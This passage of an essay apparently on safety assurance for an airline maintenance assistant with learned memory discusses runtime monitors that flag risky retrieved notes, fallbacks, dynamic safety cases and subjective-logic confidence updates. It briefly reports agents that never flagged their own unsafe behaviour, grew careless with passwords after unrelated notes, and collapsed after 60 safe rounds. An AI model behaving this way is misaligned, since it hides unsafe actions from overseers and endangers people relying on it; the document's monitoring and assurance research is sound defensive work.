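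Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor to act before the agent answers, by predicting whether a question and the notes retrieved for it would lead to a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. The reported scores imply that only about half of its alarms were correct in the medical practice, and about two in five in the registrar's office. The researchers suggest removing the suspicious notes, answering without memory or sending the case to a person, but they report no measurement of how well these responses work. Answering without memory is simple, but frequent false alarms would often deprive the agent of notes it could safely use.

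Runtime assurance depends more on the fallback than on how well the monitor can interpret the agent. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft systems with functions too complex to verify fully, describes a monitor that compares the complex function's behaviour with fixed limits and hands control to a simpler, verified function when the behaviour is at risk of breaching them. The F-15's learning controller had a similar safeguard. For the maintenance assistant, the monitor could be the program that checks every plan against the table of deferral limits.

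As a fallback, the assistant without its memory is better tested than the assistant with it, but it's still a language model, and engineers can't verify it as they would a simple function. A safer fallback is to hold the plan until a planner has reviewed it. This causes some delay while the aircraft is on the ground, and it wouldn't work for a function that has to respond within seconds in flight. The agent also can't be its own monitor, since no agent in the tests on OpenClaw and SecLaw ever flagged its own unsafe behaviour.

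### Updating the safety argument

Even good monitoring data has no effect on an approval unless someone has decided what the data would change. In many industries, developers seek approval by presenting a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind a traditional safety case: the product is fairly stable, the body of evidence is fairly stable, and people manage the process of change. All three are harder to justify for an agent that writes fifty notes a day.

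Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed keeping a system's safety argument up to date throughout its life, using an example from aviation. A dynamic safety case states the assumptions made during design so that operators can check them again in service. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to the most capable AI models.

The proposal departs from established practice. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk on their later work, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explained that, on the traditional view, an argument that has to be updated after operation begins was invalid from the start. That view suits a fuel pump, but the argument for an agent with a memory could be sound in the morning and lose one of its assumptions by the afternoon, even if nobody reasoned badly.

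For the maintenance assistant, one claim might be that no plan defers a job beyond its legal limit. The evidence would be the last test suite the assistant passed, along with the version of the memory it used. A safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold attached to a claim, could be the number of plans per thousand that the checking program rejects. If that number crossed the threshold, the claim would lapse and the airline would switch the memory off until engineers had restored the evidence. The regulator would approve these rules beforehand, much as the FDA does with a predetermined change plan.

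Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked out how such measurements might change confidence in a claim. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the standard formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

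uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 998 lawful plans and no unlawful ones, belief is 0.998. One unlawful plan lowers it only to 0.997, a weak response to what could be the first sign of a harmful rule. Zacchi departs from exact Bayesian updating so that confidence reacts faster to evidence that matters for safety. The demonstration simulated a system that detects construction cones, and nobody has shown that the method works for a language-model agent.

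A changing memory causes a further problem for any such formula. The 998 lawful plans came from the assistant with many different memories, most of them from before Monday's rule. Counting all the plans together treats these versions as one system, but restarting the count after every note would leave almost no evidence for any version. A developer could carry old evidence forward only for claims that a new note can't plausibly affect. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes existing methods that identify which parts of an argument an update affects, and the overview (2025) covers autonomous systems in general. Deciding what a sentence in a memory might affect is harder than tracing a change in a software component.

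*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for work on when and how developers should update a safety case after release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists as a research topic the rules by which new evidence should strengthen or overturn a claim.

### Matching the limits to the risk

An airline might object that these limits defeat the purpose of the memory. If the assistant can store only yes-or-no fields, forgets everything after a day and waits for an engineer to approve the rest, planners may reasonably prefer a shared spreadsheet. The objection has experimental support, since continued learning improved Zhang's agent on the tasks that were hardest for it.

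The usual reply is that the limits can depend on how serious a mistake would be. A chapter of EASA's Issue 02 already adjusts the document's objectives to the risk of each application. The airline could let the assistant write freely about how planners like their reports formatted, restrict its notes on hangar equipment to structured fields, and allow no learning about deferral limits. This would keep most of the benefit of learning for many functions.

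Separate memory stores for each function help only if the scaffold gives the model nothing but the notes for the function a question belongs to. On OpenClaw and SecLaw, harmless notes on unrelated work made agents less careful with passwords. If the assistant reads its notes on report formats while deciding about a smoke detector, those notes need the same scrutiny as its notes on repairs. Somebody also has to decide which function each question belongs to.

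The limits could also be relaxed as the agent proves reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this approach for human approval of agents' actions. But a good record is weaker evidence for an agent with a growing memory than for a fixed one, because the agent earned it with earlier versions of its memory. Shao's customer-service agent behaved safely for 60 rounds before it collapsed, and by then it might well have been given more freedom. The Consensus also lists self-improving agents as an open problem, because any assessment has to keep up with their changing properties. For functions where one mistake could be fatal, freezing the memory is still the method whose evidence is easiest to defend, although the agent then can't retain new information and a planner will have to tell it about the missing jack again.
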